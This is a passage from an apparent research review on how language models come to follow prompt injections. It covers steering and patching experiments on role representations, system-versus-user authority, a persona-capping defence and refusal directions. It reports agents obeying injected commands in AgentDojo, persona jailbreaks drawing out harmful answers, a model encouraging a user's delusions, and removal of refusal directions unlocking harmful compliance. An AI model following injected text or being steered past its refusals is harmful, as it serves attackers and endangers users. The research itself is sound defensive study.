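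The test of steering at the later point was inconclusive. With steering, 4 of 65 attacks succeeded, compared with 5 of 65 without it, and Russinovich counts this as a negative result. However, his standard defence was active in both conditions and had left few attacks to prevent. Even a fall from 5 to 0 would not have been statistically significant (p = 0.06, Fisher's exact test). In a separate search for successful wordings, the same steering cut the success rate per attempt by about a third, so steering may have an effect that the first test was too small to detect.

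### What a single exception does to a general claim

Ye and colleagues present role confusion as the mechanism behind prompt injection in language models, but they linked role readings to compliance only in gpt-oss-20b. Russinovich's positive result for the role axis adds evidence about that model, and his negative result comes from the first intervention to test this question in a different model.

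Without a defence, injection attacks on Qwen3-30B succeeded in 49% of the AgentDojo cases. If the user–tool representation doesn't influence compliance in this model, those attacks must succeed in some other way, and role confusion can't be the general explanation of prompt injection.

The narrower claim would survive, because role representation can influence compliance in gpt-oss-20b whatever happens in Qwen3-30B. The contrast between the two models does not show how common either case is. Russinovich did not measure the role axis in Llama-3.1-8B. His test on GLM-4.5-Air used attacks that rarely succeeded, and he did not take measurements on Gemma-4-31B with the attacks that work on it. The axis also runs only between "user" and "tool", so the result does not show whether forged reasoning works through CoTness.

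The behavioural direction may be the other route. Russinovich interprets it as "treat this as an instruction", which is close to instruction status, the alternative to role proposed earlier. In Qwen3-30B, this direction changes compliance but the role axis does not, as we would expect if the model represented instruction status and role separately and acted on instruction status.

Because he built the vector from the model's behaviour, it may contain anything that distinguishes followed injections from resisted ones. Subtracting it cut successful parameter manipulation by 65–79% when the injection claimed authority but by only 34% when it was a bare instruction, so claimed authority seems to be a large part of what the vector represents. The vector probably doesn't represent a general readiness to comply. When the user has told the agent to follow the document's instructions, the pattern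 in the activations is weak or absent, even though the agent often follows them.

### Whether the Qwen probe missed the role representation

A defender of the role confusion explanation could reply that Qwen3-30B does rely on a role representation, but Russinovich's probe found the wrong direction. He prefers to compute directions from differences of means rather than probe weights, but he appears not to have done so for the role axis.

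The strength of the steering could also be the problem. Russinovich measures strength in standard deviations of the activations along each direction. If "matched" means an equal number of these units, steering moves the activations less along directions where they vary less. For example, steering by 10 units moves the activations by 20 along a direction with a standard deviation of 2, but by only 5 along one with a standard deviation of 0.5.

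Some versions of the reply are less plausible. The setup could change compliance, because the behavioural direction did so in the same model. The earlier null result on forged reasoning had no such positive control. Qwen models also have readable role information, since Ye and colleagues trained accurate role probes on a closely related one. It is still unclear whether later layers use the readable direction.

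Another possibility is that Qwen3-30B treats injections as system text. Russinovich found that the injected text did not read as "system" in either model at the places he examined. But a small rise in Systemness might still give an injection some influence, even if the text isn't classified as system text. Small differences in Userness similarly accompany success in gpt-oss-20b. Gupta and Tembey found some sign of a link between Systemness and success in a newer Qwen model, though they put the untrusted text in a user message instead of tool output. Steering Qwen3-30B towards "system" would test the idea directly.

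A defender could also call the behavioural direction Qwen3-30B's true role representation. Role confusion would then explain compliance only by definition, as it does under the broad definition of role discussed earlier.

An independent check on the role axis would avoid this. An experimenter could steer a harmless passage along the axis and ask Qwen3-30B who wrote it. Suppose the model's answer changed from the web page to the user while its compliance with injections stayed the same. This would show that the axis affects how the model represents the speaker, and the negative result would be strong evidence against role confusion in that model. If neither changed, the probe probably missed the representation, and a second attempt could use the difference of means between user and tool declarations that worked in gpt-oss-20b.

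## Patching only the role component of a model's state

Patching a model's whole state from another run transfers much more than role information. Yu and colleagues patched only one direction, estimated from differences in role. In Alibaba's Qwen2.5-7B, this reversed most of the model's choices between two tools. However, the paired runs differed in which tool the user needed, not in role, so the result is hard to interpret.

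### A command to carry out or to summarise

Yu and colleagues define role by what the model should do with a piece of text. In their probe task, every prompt is a user message that contains a command, such as a sum to calculate. In half of the messages, the user asks the model to carry out the command, and in the other half, to summarise a note containing it. The command is in quotation marks in half of each group, so format varies independently of role. With 60 commands and six sets of paraphrases, there are 60 × 6 × 2 × 2 = 1,440 prompts.

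Linear probes were trained on the activations at the last token before the model responds. The strictest test reversed the link between role and format. For example, if quotation marks mostly appeared around text to be summarised in the training prompts, they mostly appeared around instructions to be carried out in the test prompts, so a probe that had learned to detect quotation marks would fail. The probes still reached an AUROC of 0.924 on Qwen2.5-7B and 0.918 on Llama-3.1-8B. A classifier given only seven surface features, including length, position and punctuation, reached 0.508.

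This rules out those surface features but not wording, because the surface classifier's inputs did not include the words. Paraphrasing does not remove the difference in meaning between a request for a summary and a request for action, so the probe may simply detect which of the two the user made.

The user is the speaker in all 1,440 prompts, so the probe measures something close to instruction status rather than who wrote the text. The study is therefore more relevant to the rival explanation of prompt injection than to the claim that models misidentify the speaker.

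### Swapping one coordinate

For the patching test, Yu and colleagues took the model's average activation for commands it was meant to carry out, subtracted the average for commands it was meant to summarise, and scaled the result to length 1. They then assembled 100 pairs of user requests, one needing a weather tool and the other a calculator. The model had to reply with only the tool's name.

Let *d* be the role direction, *h* the activations at the last token of the calculator prompt (the recipient), and *h*_D the activations at the same place in the weather prompt (the donor). The projection of a vector *x* onto *d* is P*x* = (*d* · *x*)*d*. The two patches are

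role patch = *h* + P(*h*_D − *h*)

complementary patch = *h* + (*h*_D − *h*) − P(*h*_D − *h*)

The role patch gives the recipient the donor's coordinate along *d* and leaves everything else alone. The complementary patch does the opposite.

Suppose activations had only two dimensions, with *d* = (0.6, 0.8), recipient *h* = (2, 1) and donor *h*_D = (12, 6). The difference *h*_D − *h* is (10, 5), and its coordinate along *d* is 0.6 × 10 + 0.8 × 5 = 10. Its projection onto *d* is therefore (6, 8), and the remainder is (4, −3). The role patch adds the projection to *h*, giving (8, 9), and the complementary patch adds the remainder, giving (6, −2). If the weather tool's score rises by twice the change in the first number plus the change in the second, the role patch raises it by 20 and the complementary patch by 5. Copying the whole state raises it by 25.

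The results on Qwen2.5-7B resemble this example. Each cell in the table gives the shift, which is the rise in the weather tool's logit (its raw score) relative to the calculator's. The number in brackets is the share of pairs in which the model's choice flipped to the weather tool.

| Layer | Whole state | Role patch | Complementary patch |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 0.14 (0%) | 0.08 (0%) | 0.06 (0%) |
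| 12 | 0.22 (0%) | 0.11 (0%) | 0.12 (0%) |
| 16 | 1.21 (0%) | 0.84 (0%) | 0.41 (0%) |
| 18 | 34.42 (100%) | 28.51 (82%) | 5.23 (4%) |
| 20 | 41.05 (100%) | 33.26 (96%) | 6.81 (6%) |
| 22 | 47.11 (100%) | 38.64 (98%) | 7.52 (7%) |

From layer 18 on, patching the role component produces 81–83% of the shift produced by patching the whole state, and patching the complement produces 15–17%. The flip rates exaggerate this difference. A choice flips only when the shift overcomes the model's original preference, so a moderate shift flips almost no choices.

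The two partial shifts add up to about 98% of the whole. Tanyel and Ayvaz (2026), in *Whose Effect Is It?*, prove that the effects of perpendicular parts should add up like this if the model responds roughly linearly. They also show that patching one part can have a larger effect than patching the whole state, because the rest has the opposite effect. In the example above, if the score depended only on the second number, the role patch would raise it by 8 and the whole-state patch would raise it by only 5. Yu and colleagues' role patch never has a larger effect than their whole-state patch.

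### Why a role direction would carry a tool choice

In both prompts of a pair, the user wants the request carried out. If *d* represented only role, the donor and recipient would have almost the same coordinate along it, and swapping that coordinate would do almost nothing. The large effect shows that *d* also carries information about which tool to use. Yu and colleagues acknowledge that they tested sensitivity along the direction and did not isolate a contrast in role.

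The direction carries a surprising amount of that information. Wu, Wang and colleagues (2026) ran a similar test in *Tool Calling is Linearly Readable and Steerable in Language Models*, using directions built from the tools themselves. They averaged the last-token activations over a few requests for each tool, then subtracted one tool's average from another's. Across five models, at the layers where patching the whole difference had a clear effect, the part along this direction accounted for 30–84% of that effect. Yu and colleagues' direction falls near the top of that range, even though it was estimated without any contrast between tools.

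One possible reason is that the probe task and the tool task overlap in content. Yu and colleagues illustrate both with the same sum. If many of the 60 commands were calculations, the average difference between carrying out a command and summarising it would include preparation for a calculation. Swapping that component with the one from a weather request could then change which tool the model calls without changing anything about role.

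The direction could also reflect what the model is about to write. At the last token, activations increasingly encode the next word, and a model that is about to act begins its reply with different words from one that is about to summarise. Wu and colleagues tested this on their own directions by removing the part aligned with the output weights of the tools' names. At the middle layers where steering had the largest advantage over those output weights, 92–100% of the tool switches remained, but almost none remained at the last layer. The same test on the role direction would show how much of its effect comes from favouring particular words.

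Activations may instead vary so much along a few directions that the directions for many unrelated contrasts overlap. Experimenters could check this with a direction from another contrast, such as formal versus informal requests. The patch may also work through a pathway that the model does not normally use, an artefact that *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (2023) describes.

The 100 pairs do little to distinguish these explanations, because they all contrast the same two tools. The effect is consistent across wordings, but the pairs amount to only one test of whether the role direction lines up with a tool contrast. Yu and colleagues also used a set of six tools, which gives 15 possible contrasts, but they report only whole-state patches for that set.

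A direct test of role would keep the command the same and change what the user wants done with it. The user would ask the model to carry out the command in the donor prompt and to summarise it in the recipient prompt. If patching the role component made the model carry out the command and patching the complement did not, a difference in tools could not explain the role direction's effect on behaviour.

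### Swapping states between hijacked and resisted runs

Yu and colleagues also patched agents facing actual injections in AgentDojo's Slack tasks. They paired a run in which the agent followed the injection with one in which it resisted, matching the user task and the form of tool output. At the last token before the agent's next action, they copied the whole state from one run to the other.

At layer 20, copying the role component from a hijacked run raised compliance to 65.4% in runs that had originally resisted. Copying it from a resisting run lowered compliance to 15.2% in runs that had originally been hijacked. In the resisting runs, compliance was 5.6% with a random direction, 6.1% with random activations at the same layer, and 7.5% with a patch at an earlier position.

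These controls are more convincing than those in Mogford's patching test, where random changes lowered compliance as much as the real patch did. Here the real patch raised compliance and random changes did not, so the effect depends on something specific in the copied state. But that state comes from just before the agent acts, and it may already contain the decision to take the attacker's action. The patch shows where the decision is but doesn't show whether a role representation produced it.

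### Editing different positions

The remaining tests subtract a direction instead of copying a state. For the Slack and Workspace tasks, the direction is the average state in hijacked runs minus the average state in resisted runs, so it is based on outcomes, not role labels. Like Russinovich's behavioural direction, it may contain much besides role.

The editing rule is

new state = *h* − λ × max(0, *d* · *h* − benign average) × *d*

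where λ sets the strength and the benign average comes from prompts without an attack. Yu and colleagues applied this edit at several positions in 96 runs per model.

| Position of the edit | Compliance, Qwen2.5-7B | Compliance, Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|
| No edit | 84.4% | 83.3% |
| Last token before the action | 31.3% | 33.3% |
| Injected command | 28.1% | 30.2% |
| Random token | 83.3% | 82.3% |

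The result for the injected command fits the experiments on gpt-oss-20b, where changing activations over the command's own tokens also changed compliance. The random-token control is weaker than it looks, because the edit is proportional to how far the state exceeds the benign average, and a random token may barely exceed it. The edit strength, λ, was 32 in the AgentDojo evaluations that report it. At that strength, an excess of 2 would lead to a subtraction of 64, but an excess of 0.1 would lead to a subtraction of only 3.2. Controls that use random directions have the same problem.

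The agents still completed about 95% of ordinary tasks when there was no attack, but this does not show that the edits in attacked runs were harmless. The rule leaves states at or below the benign average unedited, and it probably makes smaller edits to benign states above that average than to attacked states.

### A role direction tested on agent runs

A larger evaluation compared a direction derived from role labels in controlled prompts with one derived from outcomes. It tested each model on 240 new Slack runs with injections.

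| Direction subtracted | Compliance, Qwen2.5-7B | Compliance, Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 34.6% | 32.5% |
| Random | 34.2% | 32.1% |
| Role labels | 33.8% | 31.6% |
| Slack outcomes | 21.2% | 19.5% |

Patching the role direction had almost no effect on compliance, although the same direction, at the same layer, had separated hijacked from resisted runs with an AUROC of 0.727 in a separate set of AgentDojo runs on Qwen2.5-7B. Patching the outcome direction, the positive control, did have an effect. This pattern would result if a common cause influenced both the role reading and compliance.

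Russinovich's similar result in Qwen3-30B left open whether Qwen models act on a text's status as an instruction rather than on who is speaking. Yu and colleagues' role direction is closer to instruction status, and editing along it did not work on Slack either. But that direction may not have captured how the model represents instructions in longer agent runs, and the edits along the two directions may have differed in size.

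Yu and colleagues found that directions estimated from role labels did reduce compliance in the settings where they were estimated. A direction estimated from role pairs in synthetic tool outputs lowered compliance with attacks in tool outputs from 85.2% to 15.4%. Another direction, estimated by contrasting trusted system text with untrusted text from an agent's stored memory, lowered compliance with memory attacks from 62.4% to 18.5%. These results are better evidence than the tool-choice test that role-related information affects compliance, though the contrasted texts may differ in more than role.

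The effects did not transfer well. The tool-output direction left compliance near its baseline for Slack and memory attacks. Transfer was weak even between two AgentDojo suites. A direction from Slack runs lowered compliance in Workspace only from 31.2% to 30.5%, and a direction from Workspace runs lowered compliance in Slack from 34.6% to 32.2%.

The edits transfer less between channels than we would expect if one shared role representation controlled compliance everywhere. A shared signal still seems to exist. When Yu and colleagues removed the directions that identify the channel (the external source or environment), the AUROC for role fell only from 0.972 to 0.958. The readable role signal is therefore much more general than the effective edits. One explanation is that each direction used for editing combines role with details of its setting, such as the action an attacker usually requests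 there. A stronger test would isolate what these directions share and apply edits of equal size in every channel.

### Choosing a layer by probe accuracy

A probe can read role from the model's state at much earlier layers than those where the role patch affects tool choice. In a separate test on Qwen2.5-7B, a probe classified source roles in tool outputs perfectly from layer 4, even with templates it had not seen in training. The role patch flipped no tool choices at layers 8 to 16.

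But copying the *whole* state at those early layers flipped no tool choices either. Without a positive control, the null result for the role component cannot show that the model ignores role there. The last token probably does not hold the tool choice yet. Later layers can still read the request from its own tokens, so patching the last token early makes little difference.

Wu and colleagues' results support this explanation, because their whole-state patches also became effective only partway through each model. In Llama-3.1-8B, copying the whole difference recovered 12% of the gap between two tools at layer 12 and 68% at layer 16. Yu and colleagues found a sharp rise between layers 14 and 16 of the same model. The depth gap thus reflects the layer at which the tool choice reaches the last token, and would probably appear whatever direction the experimenter patched.

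On AgentDojo, the role direction separated hijacked from resisted runs better at layer 24 than at layer 20 (AUROC 0.835 against 0.727), but editing the last token was less effective at layer 24. In the 96 runs used for the position tests, editing that token along the outcome direction left compliance at 54.2% at layer 24, compared with 31.3% at layer 20. In runs of three or more steps, the figures were 84.1% and 38.6%. Editing the whole tool output at layer 24 left overall compliance at 32.3%, which suggests that positions other than the last token still carried the injection's influence.

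Studies of other models also find that probe accuracy is an unreliable guide to where steering will work. *Read-Best Is Not Steer-Best* (2026) reports that in three multimodal models, the best layer for probing ranged from 29% to 100% of the way through the network, while the best layer for steering stayed between 48% and 74%. *A Probe Shift Is Not a Fairness Fix* (2026) found that the relationship in speech models depends on the task. Probe accuracy was uncorrelated with the benefit of steering for speaker sex in one model (0.004) but clearly correlated with it for age in another (0.64). *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) reports that some middle-layer activations in vision models influenced the output although probes could barely read them, so searching only where a probe works well could miss an effective site.

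*Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed* (Billa, 2026) tests another way to predict which layers can be steered. It applies a model's output weights directly to the activations at each layer and checks whether they already give the right answer. Steering with a difference of means worked best at the layers where they did, which were mostly late. This may explain why information that can be read from earlier layers can have no effect there. It doesn't fully fit the tool-choice results, though, since Wu and colleagues could remove the output-aligned part in middle layers with little loss.

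It helps to patch the whole state first, then test the role component only at layers and positions where the whole-state patch changes behaviour. The whole-state result also provides a reference point for judging the size of the narrower edit's effect. *The belief-action gap in language model agents* (2026) found that a probe could read how decided an agent was from its last 12 reasoning tokens, but steering at those tokens produced the intended action in only 3.6% of cases, no more than a random vector did. Replacing the entire state there succeeded in only 20.8% of cases, so even a perfect edit of one component would probably have had a modest effect.

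## Steering tests on system authority and assigned personas

So far, "role" has meant the source that a model assigns to a piece of text. Two related kinds of role raise the same causal question. When the system and the user give opposite instructions, a model may represent one of them as in charge. A model can also speak as a persona, such as a helpful assistant or a pirate. Researchers can read both kinds of role from a model's activations, and several have tried to change the model's behaviour by editing those activations.

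### Conflicts between the system and the user

Zeng (2025), in *Who is In Charge?*, gave Llama-3.1-8B prompts with two conflicting instructions, such as to write at least ten sentences and to write fewer than five. In some prompts, one instruction came from the system and the other from the user. In the rest, both were in the user's message, but one had more social backing than the other: a chief executive versus an intern, *Nature* versus a personal blog, or a majority of professionals versus a minority. Llama usually ignores the system's instruction when it conflicts with the user's, but obeys the instruction with more social backing when both are in the user's message.

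Linear probes at the last token before the reply predicted which instruction Llama would follow, with an AUROC above 0.89 for every kind of conflict. The probes for the three social conflicts had similar weights, but the weights for system–user conflicts were almost perpendicular to them. This suggests that no single signal of authority determines which instruction Llama follows in all these conflicts.

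Zeng then tried to make Llama obey the system as reliably as it obeys a majority, by adding this vector at layer 12:

steering vector = average for majority–minority conflicts − average for system–user conflicts

The vector pushed the text in the same direction whichever side had asked for it.

| System's instruction | User's instruction | Effect of strong steering | Side favoured |
|---|---|---|---|
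| Fewer than 5 words | At least 30 words | Shorter answer | System |
| At least 30 words | Fewer than 5 words | Shorter answer | User |
| Use "like" at least 10 times | Use "like" fewer than 2 times | 20 uses | System |
| Use "like" fewer than 2 times | Use "like" at least 10 times | 339 uses | User |

Zeng concludes that the vector strengthens instruction-following regardless of who gives the instruction. However, a vector that only damages the text could produce the same numbers. The 339 uses of "like" came from one repeated phrase. At the highest strength shown for the first task, the answer was nine ungrammatical words, which is still over the system's limit. A random vector of the same length also shortened the answers in that task.

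A conflict between instructions to write in French and in English is a better test, because broken text satisfies neither instruction. In Zeng's examples of this conflict, steering did not consistently make the model follow the system instruction. In one example, the unsteered model followed the system instruction and wrote a post in French, while the steered model replied in English that it could only respond in French.

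The vector was also poorly suited to its purpose because it captures several differences between the two sets of prompts at once. The sets differ in how often Llama obeys the favoured instruction, whether the system gives an instruction at all, and whether the text cites a survey.

### A direction that favours the system

In *How Language Models Choose Sides*, Balp-Straffon, Hsu and colleagues (2026) built their steering vectors from conflicts in which the model followed the system and conflicts in which it followed the user. They also wrote 41 pairs of incompatible instructions that a program can check. Each instruction came from the system in half of its pair's trials and from the user in the other half.

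They first measured how much it matters that an instruction comes from the system:

effect of the system channel = compliance with an instruction in the system message − compliance with the same instruction when both are in the user message

This effect was +45 percentage points for Gemma-4-31B and +20 for gpt-oss-20b, but −29 for Llama-3.1-8B. Llama followed the system in only 10% of conflicts, although it followed almost every instruction when there was no conflict.

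Llama's activations nevertheless predicted which side's instruction the model would follow. The best probe had a balanced accuracy (the average of its accuracy on the two outcomes) of 97%. A classifier given only the type of conflict, the style of the two messages and which side gave which instruction reached 80%. Much of the probe's accuracy could therefore come from recognising these features of the prompt. Zeng reports no such baseline.

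The probe detects the likely outcome, but not necessarily a representation of authority. If the model had a general representation of system authority, a probe trained on one category of conflict should work on others. Probes averaged 68% accuracy in Qwen2.5-7B and 65% in gpt-oss-20b on the category they were trained on, but only 50% and 56% on other categories, where guessing gives 50%.

Balp-Straffon and colleagues tested steering only on Llama-3.1-8B, using four of the conflicts. They fitted one probe per conflict at layer 12 and averaged the four directions. Each rate in the table is based on 768 replies, excluding those that were repetitive or otherwise broken.

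| Direction added | Compliance with the system |
|---|---|
| None | 13.2% |
| A single conflict's probe, at strength 5 | 11–26% |
| Mean of the four probes, at strength 5 | 39.5% |
| Mean of the four probes, at strength 7 | 53.0% |
| The direction that best separates the outcomes of all four conflicts | 15.6% |

In the last row, the direction that predicts best again differs from the one that steers best. Excluding broken replies matters here because the program can count them as obeying the system. In one setting with a probe trained on all four conflicts together, it counted 27.6% of replies as obeying, although 98.3% of all replies were repetition loops.

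Averaging may help because it shrinks the part of each probe's direction that is specific to its own conflict. Suppose each of four probe directions is the sum of a shared part of length 1 and a conflict-specific part of length 2, with all these parts at right angles to one another. The cosine between each probe and the shared part is then 1/√5, or about 0.45. Averaging the four probes keeps the shared part at length 1 but shrinks the specific parts to a combined length of 1, which raises the cosine to 1/√2, or about 0.71.

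### Swapping the two instructions

If the averaged direction really favours the system, it should do so whichever instruction the system gives. At strength 7, it did so in two of the four conflicts.

| Conflict | System asks for the first option | System asks for the second option |
|---|---|---|
| Bulleted or numbered list | 97% | Above 65% |
| Starting with "Hello" or "Greetings" | Above 65% | 67% |
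| JSON (a data format) or plain English | Near 0% | 85% |
| Past or present tense | Near 0% | 95% |

The results for lists and opening words are good evidence of an effect specific to authority. A vector that only favoured bullet points would raise compliance with the system instruction in one arrangement and lower it in the other. Compliance before steering averaged only 13.2% over the eight arrangements, so at most one of these four could have started above 65%. Steering must therefore have raised compliance in both arrangements of at least one of these two conflicts.

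The other two conflicts look more like Zeng's result. Steered replies used plain English and avoided the past tense regardless of whether the system or the user had asked for this. Some of the "present tense" replies were in the future tense, which the checking program accepted because it mainly counted past-tense verbs.

Steering also broke many replies. The rates in the table average at least 59%, but the overall rate, which leaves out broken replies, is 53%. This suggests that the arrangements where steering worked probably had more broken replies than those where it failed.

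Balp-Straffon and colleagues acknowledge that their causal evidence covers one model and four conflicts. They also derived the vector from the same four conflicts they tested it on, all of which concern form rather than safety. The vector may make the model treat the system's text more as an instruction to act on, without changing any representation of who is in charge.

### The assistant axis

The most detailed study of personas is *The Assistant Axis* (Lu, Gallagher and colleagues, ICML 2026). The researchers asked Gemma 2 27B, Qwen3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B to play 275 characters, including a consultant, a ghost and a pirate. Each character answered 240 questions under each of five system prompts. Another language model judged which answers were in character, and the researchers averaged the activations over those answers.

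The main dimension along which these averages varied was similar in all three models. It ran from characters such as bards and ghosts to evaluators and consultants, and the models' ordinary answers lay close to the consultants' end. Lu and colleagues therefore defined

assistant axis = average for ordinary answers − average for answers fully in character

Other language models played users in conversations of up to 15 turns to test how a model moves along this axis. Coding and writing tasks kept the tested models near the assistant end. Conversations about emotional problems or AI consciousness moved them steadily away from that end, though nobody had asked them to play a character.

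The latest user message explained 53–77% of the variation in the model's position on the axis at the next reply, but only about 10% of the change from the previous reply. Position therefore depends mostly on what the user has just written. This makes a common cause a serious possibility, because an emotional or provocative message could move the model along the axis and separately draw out a harmful reply.

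Lu and colleagues had Qwen play a character for one turn and then asked it a harmful question. The further its first answer was from the assistant end of the axis, the more often Qwen complied with the harmful request, with correlations of 0.39–0.52. But an angel and a demon were about equally far from the assistant end, and Qwen complied more as the demon. The character a model plays therefore affects compliance in ways that its position on the axis does not capture.

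### Capping the movement

To test whether the movement matters, Lu and colleagues limited how far the activations could move from the assistant end. With *v* as the axis scaled to length 1, *h* as the activations at one token and τ as the limit, the edit is

new activations = *h* + max(0, τ − *h* · *v*) × *v*

If τ is 5 and a token's position on the axis is 3, the cap moves it to 5. A token at 8 stays where it is. The cap acted on every token in layers 46 to 53 of 64 in Qwen and 56 to 71 of 80 in Llama.

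The cap was tested on 1,100 prompts that tell the model to adopt a harmful persona. Without the cap, 65–89% of these prompts produced harmful answers across the three models, compared with 0.5–4.5% for the same questions without the persona. In Qwen and Llama, the cap reduced harmful answers by nearly 60% and left performance on four benchmarks (instruction-following, general knowledge, mathematics and emotional intelligence) about the same. The layers and the limit were chosen using these same tests, so the reduction may be somewhat smaller on new prompts.

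### Why blocking a shift is a better test than adding one

The steering experiments on system authority added a shift that the text had not produced. They can show that a direction can change behaviour, but not that it does so under a real prompt. In the persona test, the cap prevents most of the movement along the axis but leaves the persona prompt in place, so the prompt can still affect behaviour in every other way. If harmful compliance then falls, and the cap has no other effect, the movement caused part of the prompt's effect.

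Suppose a persona prompt raises harmful compliance from 2% to 80%, a total effect of 78 points, and the cap brings it down to 32%. The cap blocks the movement, so the remaining 30-point increase estimates the direct effect. The other 48 points depended on the movement.

Blocking the shift also detects the interaction described earlier, in which a model complies only when the prompt and the shift are both present. In that case, adding the shift without the prompt would do nothing, but blocking it while the prompt is present would remove the prompt's whole effect on compliance.

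Adding a shift can also have little effect on compliance because the prompt has already produced most of it. In *The Assistant Persona Differs Across Languages in Activation Space*, Yoo, Rozen and Harris (2026) steered Qwen3-32B during a persona jailbreak (a prompt that uses a persona to get around safety training) translated into nine languages. Pushing the model further from the assistant end of the axis raised harmful help only from 51.1% to 57.7%, while pushing it towards that end lowered harmful help to 22.9%. The larger drop suggests that the axis does affect compliance, despite the small increase.

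In *Refusal Lives Downstream of Persona in Chat Models*, Zhong and Li (2026) added a "compliant persona" vector at layer 20 of Llama-3.1-8B, and refusals of harmful requests fell from 97.4% to 1.6%. Removing the activations' component along that vector at the same layer restored refusals to 96.8%, while removing a random component had no effect. But this removal came immediately after the addition and deleted what had just been added, so refusals were almost certain to return. To show that real persona prompts work through this vector, an experiment would have to block a shift produced by such a prompt.

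Lu and colleagues also replayed whole conversations with the cap on, using the same user messages. In one, Qwen had encouraged a user's delusions about conscious AI, but with the cap it gave cautious answers. The cap's direct effect on a later reply may not explain the whole difference, because that reply also depends on the model's earlier replies, which were milder too.

### What else the cap may remove

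The estimate of 48 points assumes that the cap blocks the persona shift and changes nothing else. But the axis is a difference of means, so it may mix several features. It points toward traits such as "transparent" and "grounded" and away from "dramatic" and "subversive". The cap may therefore reduce harm partly by suppressing a theatrical style or a willingness to break rules, whichever character the model is playing.

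The cap also changes text that has not drifted. Lu and colleagues set τ at the 25th percentile of positions across all their answers, which they say is roughly the average position of ordinary assistant answers. Many ordinary answers must fall below that average, so the cap would change them too. To block only the effect of a persona prompt, a cap would have to return each answer to the position it would have had without the prompt.

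The problem is larger outside English. Yoo and colleagues measured the average position of Qwen3-32B's ordinary answers in 31 languages. Only the English average was above the limit that Lu and colleagues had set using English text, so the cap would change the model's default state in the other 30 languages, most of all in those with little text on the web.

When Lu and colleagues steered models towards the assistant end of the assistant axis, the models usually still answered the question but gave harmless advice, so most of the reduction in harm does not seem to come from extra refusals. Zhong and Li found that the axis was nearly perpendicular to the refusal direction in two smaller models (cosines of −0.12 and −0.06). Moving a model along one therefore hardly moves it along the other at the same layer, though later layers could still connect them.

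The four benchmarks would probably miss some of the cap's harmful side effects. Requests to write in a particular voice also moved the models away from the assistant end, so the cap might make fiction blander, which none of the benchmarks measures. A control to test whether the cap's effects are specific to this direction would cap an unrelated direction, with edits of the same size and frequency.

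### Occupational personas

In *What Roles Do System Prompts Really Assign?*, Sampedro Mazon, Yoon and Saad (2026) checked whether their persona vectors were reliable before using them to steer. They studied six occupational roles in Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B, including a corporate lawyer who handles mergers and a professor of corporate law. The models answered the same questions in every role, and most of the questions were outside that role's field. For each question, they subtracted the activations under the model's default prompt from those under the role's prompt, so that the vector would represent the role rather than the topic.

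They then made three checks.

- Stability: they extracted each vector 30 times. At a sampling temperature of 1.0, where the model's answers vary considerably, the average cosine between repeated extractions of a role was still 0.91–0.98. Every extraction was closer to the average for its own role than to that of any other.
- Separability: the vectors for similar roles, such as the lawyer and the law professor, remained distinguishable.
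- Consistency across topics: vectors built only from questions inside a role's field agreed with those built only from questions outside it, more than they agreed with the vectors of other roles.

The vectors passed these checks in both models but steered Qwen more strongly than Llama. Without a role prompt, adding the vector raised the share of coherent answers fully in role by up to 22.8 percentage points in Qwen and 7.0 in Llama. This at best matched a role prompt in Qwen, and was about 20 points worse than one in Llama. A vector can therefore be a stable and distinctive sign of a role without giving much control over whether the model adopts that role.

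The gap in Llama suggests that a role prompt has effects that adding this vector doesn't reproduce. The prompt may work through other parts of the activations. Alternatively, the vector may need to be present while the model reads the question, and the researchers added it only to the tokens after the prompt. Removing the vector from prompted runs would test whether the prompt works through it, as the cap does for the assistant axis.

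Combining the vector with a role prompt raised the success rate by 5.0 to 7.8 points over the prompt alone wherever the answers stayed coherent. Over 30 turns, however, the role faded about as fast as with the prompt alone.

### Changing the role or changing behaviour in general

Testing whether an effect is specific to a role requires varying the role separately from the behaviour. For system authority, swapping the two instructions does this. The averaged direction passed this test for lists and opening words but failed it for JSON and tense. For occupations, Sampedro Mazon and colleagues scored each answer against the criteria for all six roles, since a vector that only made answers more fluent or confident would raise all six scores. They also asked a language model to identify the role without telling it the intended one. They conclude that steering made the models express the particular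 role, strongly in Qwen and weakly in Llama.

The evidence for a role-specific effect is therefore better for occupations than for authority. But the occupation experiments measured whether answers sounded like a lawyer or a professor, not whether the model obeyed anyone. The cap on the assistant axis changed harmful compliance, but this effect is harder to classify because becoming more harmless could reflect either the assistant persona or a general change in behaviour. In one conversation, capped Qwen still agreed to play a dealer in inside information but suggested legal alternatives or refused when asked for anything harmful, which suggests that the cap does not simply end role-play. A larger test could measure how well capped models stay in character when they play harmless roles.

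Steering can also make a model act more like a type of person without helping it imitate a particular one. Jeong, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Investigating Assistant Bias in LLM User Simulators Using a Role Vector*, built a vector from a model's reflections on the same conversations from the user's side and from the assistant's. Adding it to Qwen 3.5 9B made the model's messages shorter and more casual, like those of real users, and subtracting it did the opposite. When asked to predict the turn at which real users would give up on a conversation, the model predicted that they would give up in 48% of conversations without steering and 67% with strong steering. It picked the right turn in 4.4% of conversations in both cases. Steering also exaggerated the behaviour the simulated users had been told to show, by an average of 17.9 points compared with real users, and could override their individual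 profiles.

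## What tests on refusal show about compliance directions

Researchers have tested refusal by intervention more often than any other compliance behaviour, so it is a good guide to how much such tests can establish. *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (Arditi, Obeso and colleagues, 2024) reported the first result, which was that one difference-of-means vector in each chat model seemed to control refusal. Removing that direction from the activations made the models answer harmful requests they would otherwise refuse, and adding it made them refuse harmless ones. Arditi and colleagues described the direction as necessary and sufficient for refusal.

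A direction that passes both tests influences behaviour but may not be the whole mechanism. Suppose a model represents first that a request is harmful, then that it will refuse, and then the opening words of its refusal. Removing any one of these three representations would prevent the refusal, and adding any one would produce it. An experimenter who had found only the second could wrongly conclude that it was the only cause of refusal.

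### Several directions for one behaviour

Wollschläger and colleagues (2025), in *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models*, searched for refusal directions by optimisation instead of averaging activations. According to the summary in *Minionese* (2026), a study of safety across languages, they found "cones" of directions that control refusal. A cone contains every positively weighted mixture of a few basic directions, so it holds infinitely many directions that each control refusal. They also found that perpendicular directions aren't necessarily separate mechanisms, because later layers can link them.

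In *On the Steering Dimensionality of Refusal in Language Models*, Wang, Miehling and colleagues (2026) steered Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-3B with one, two, three and five directions. One direction was enough to control refusals of harmful requests, and using more added little control.

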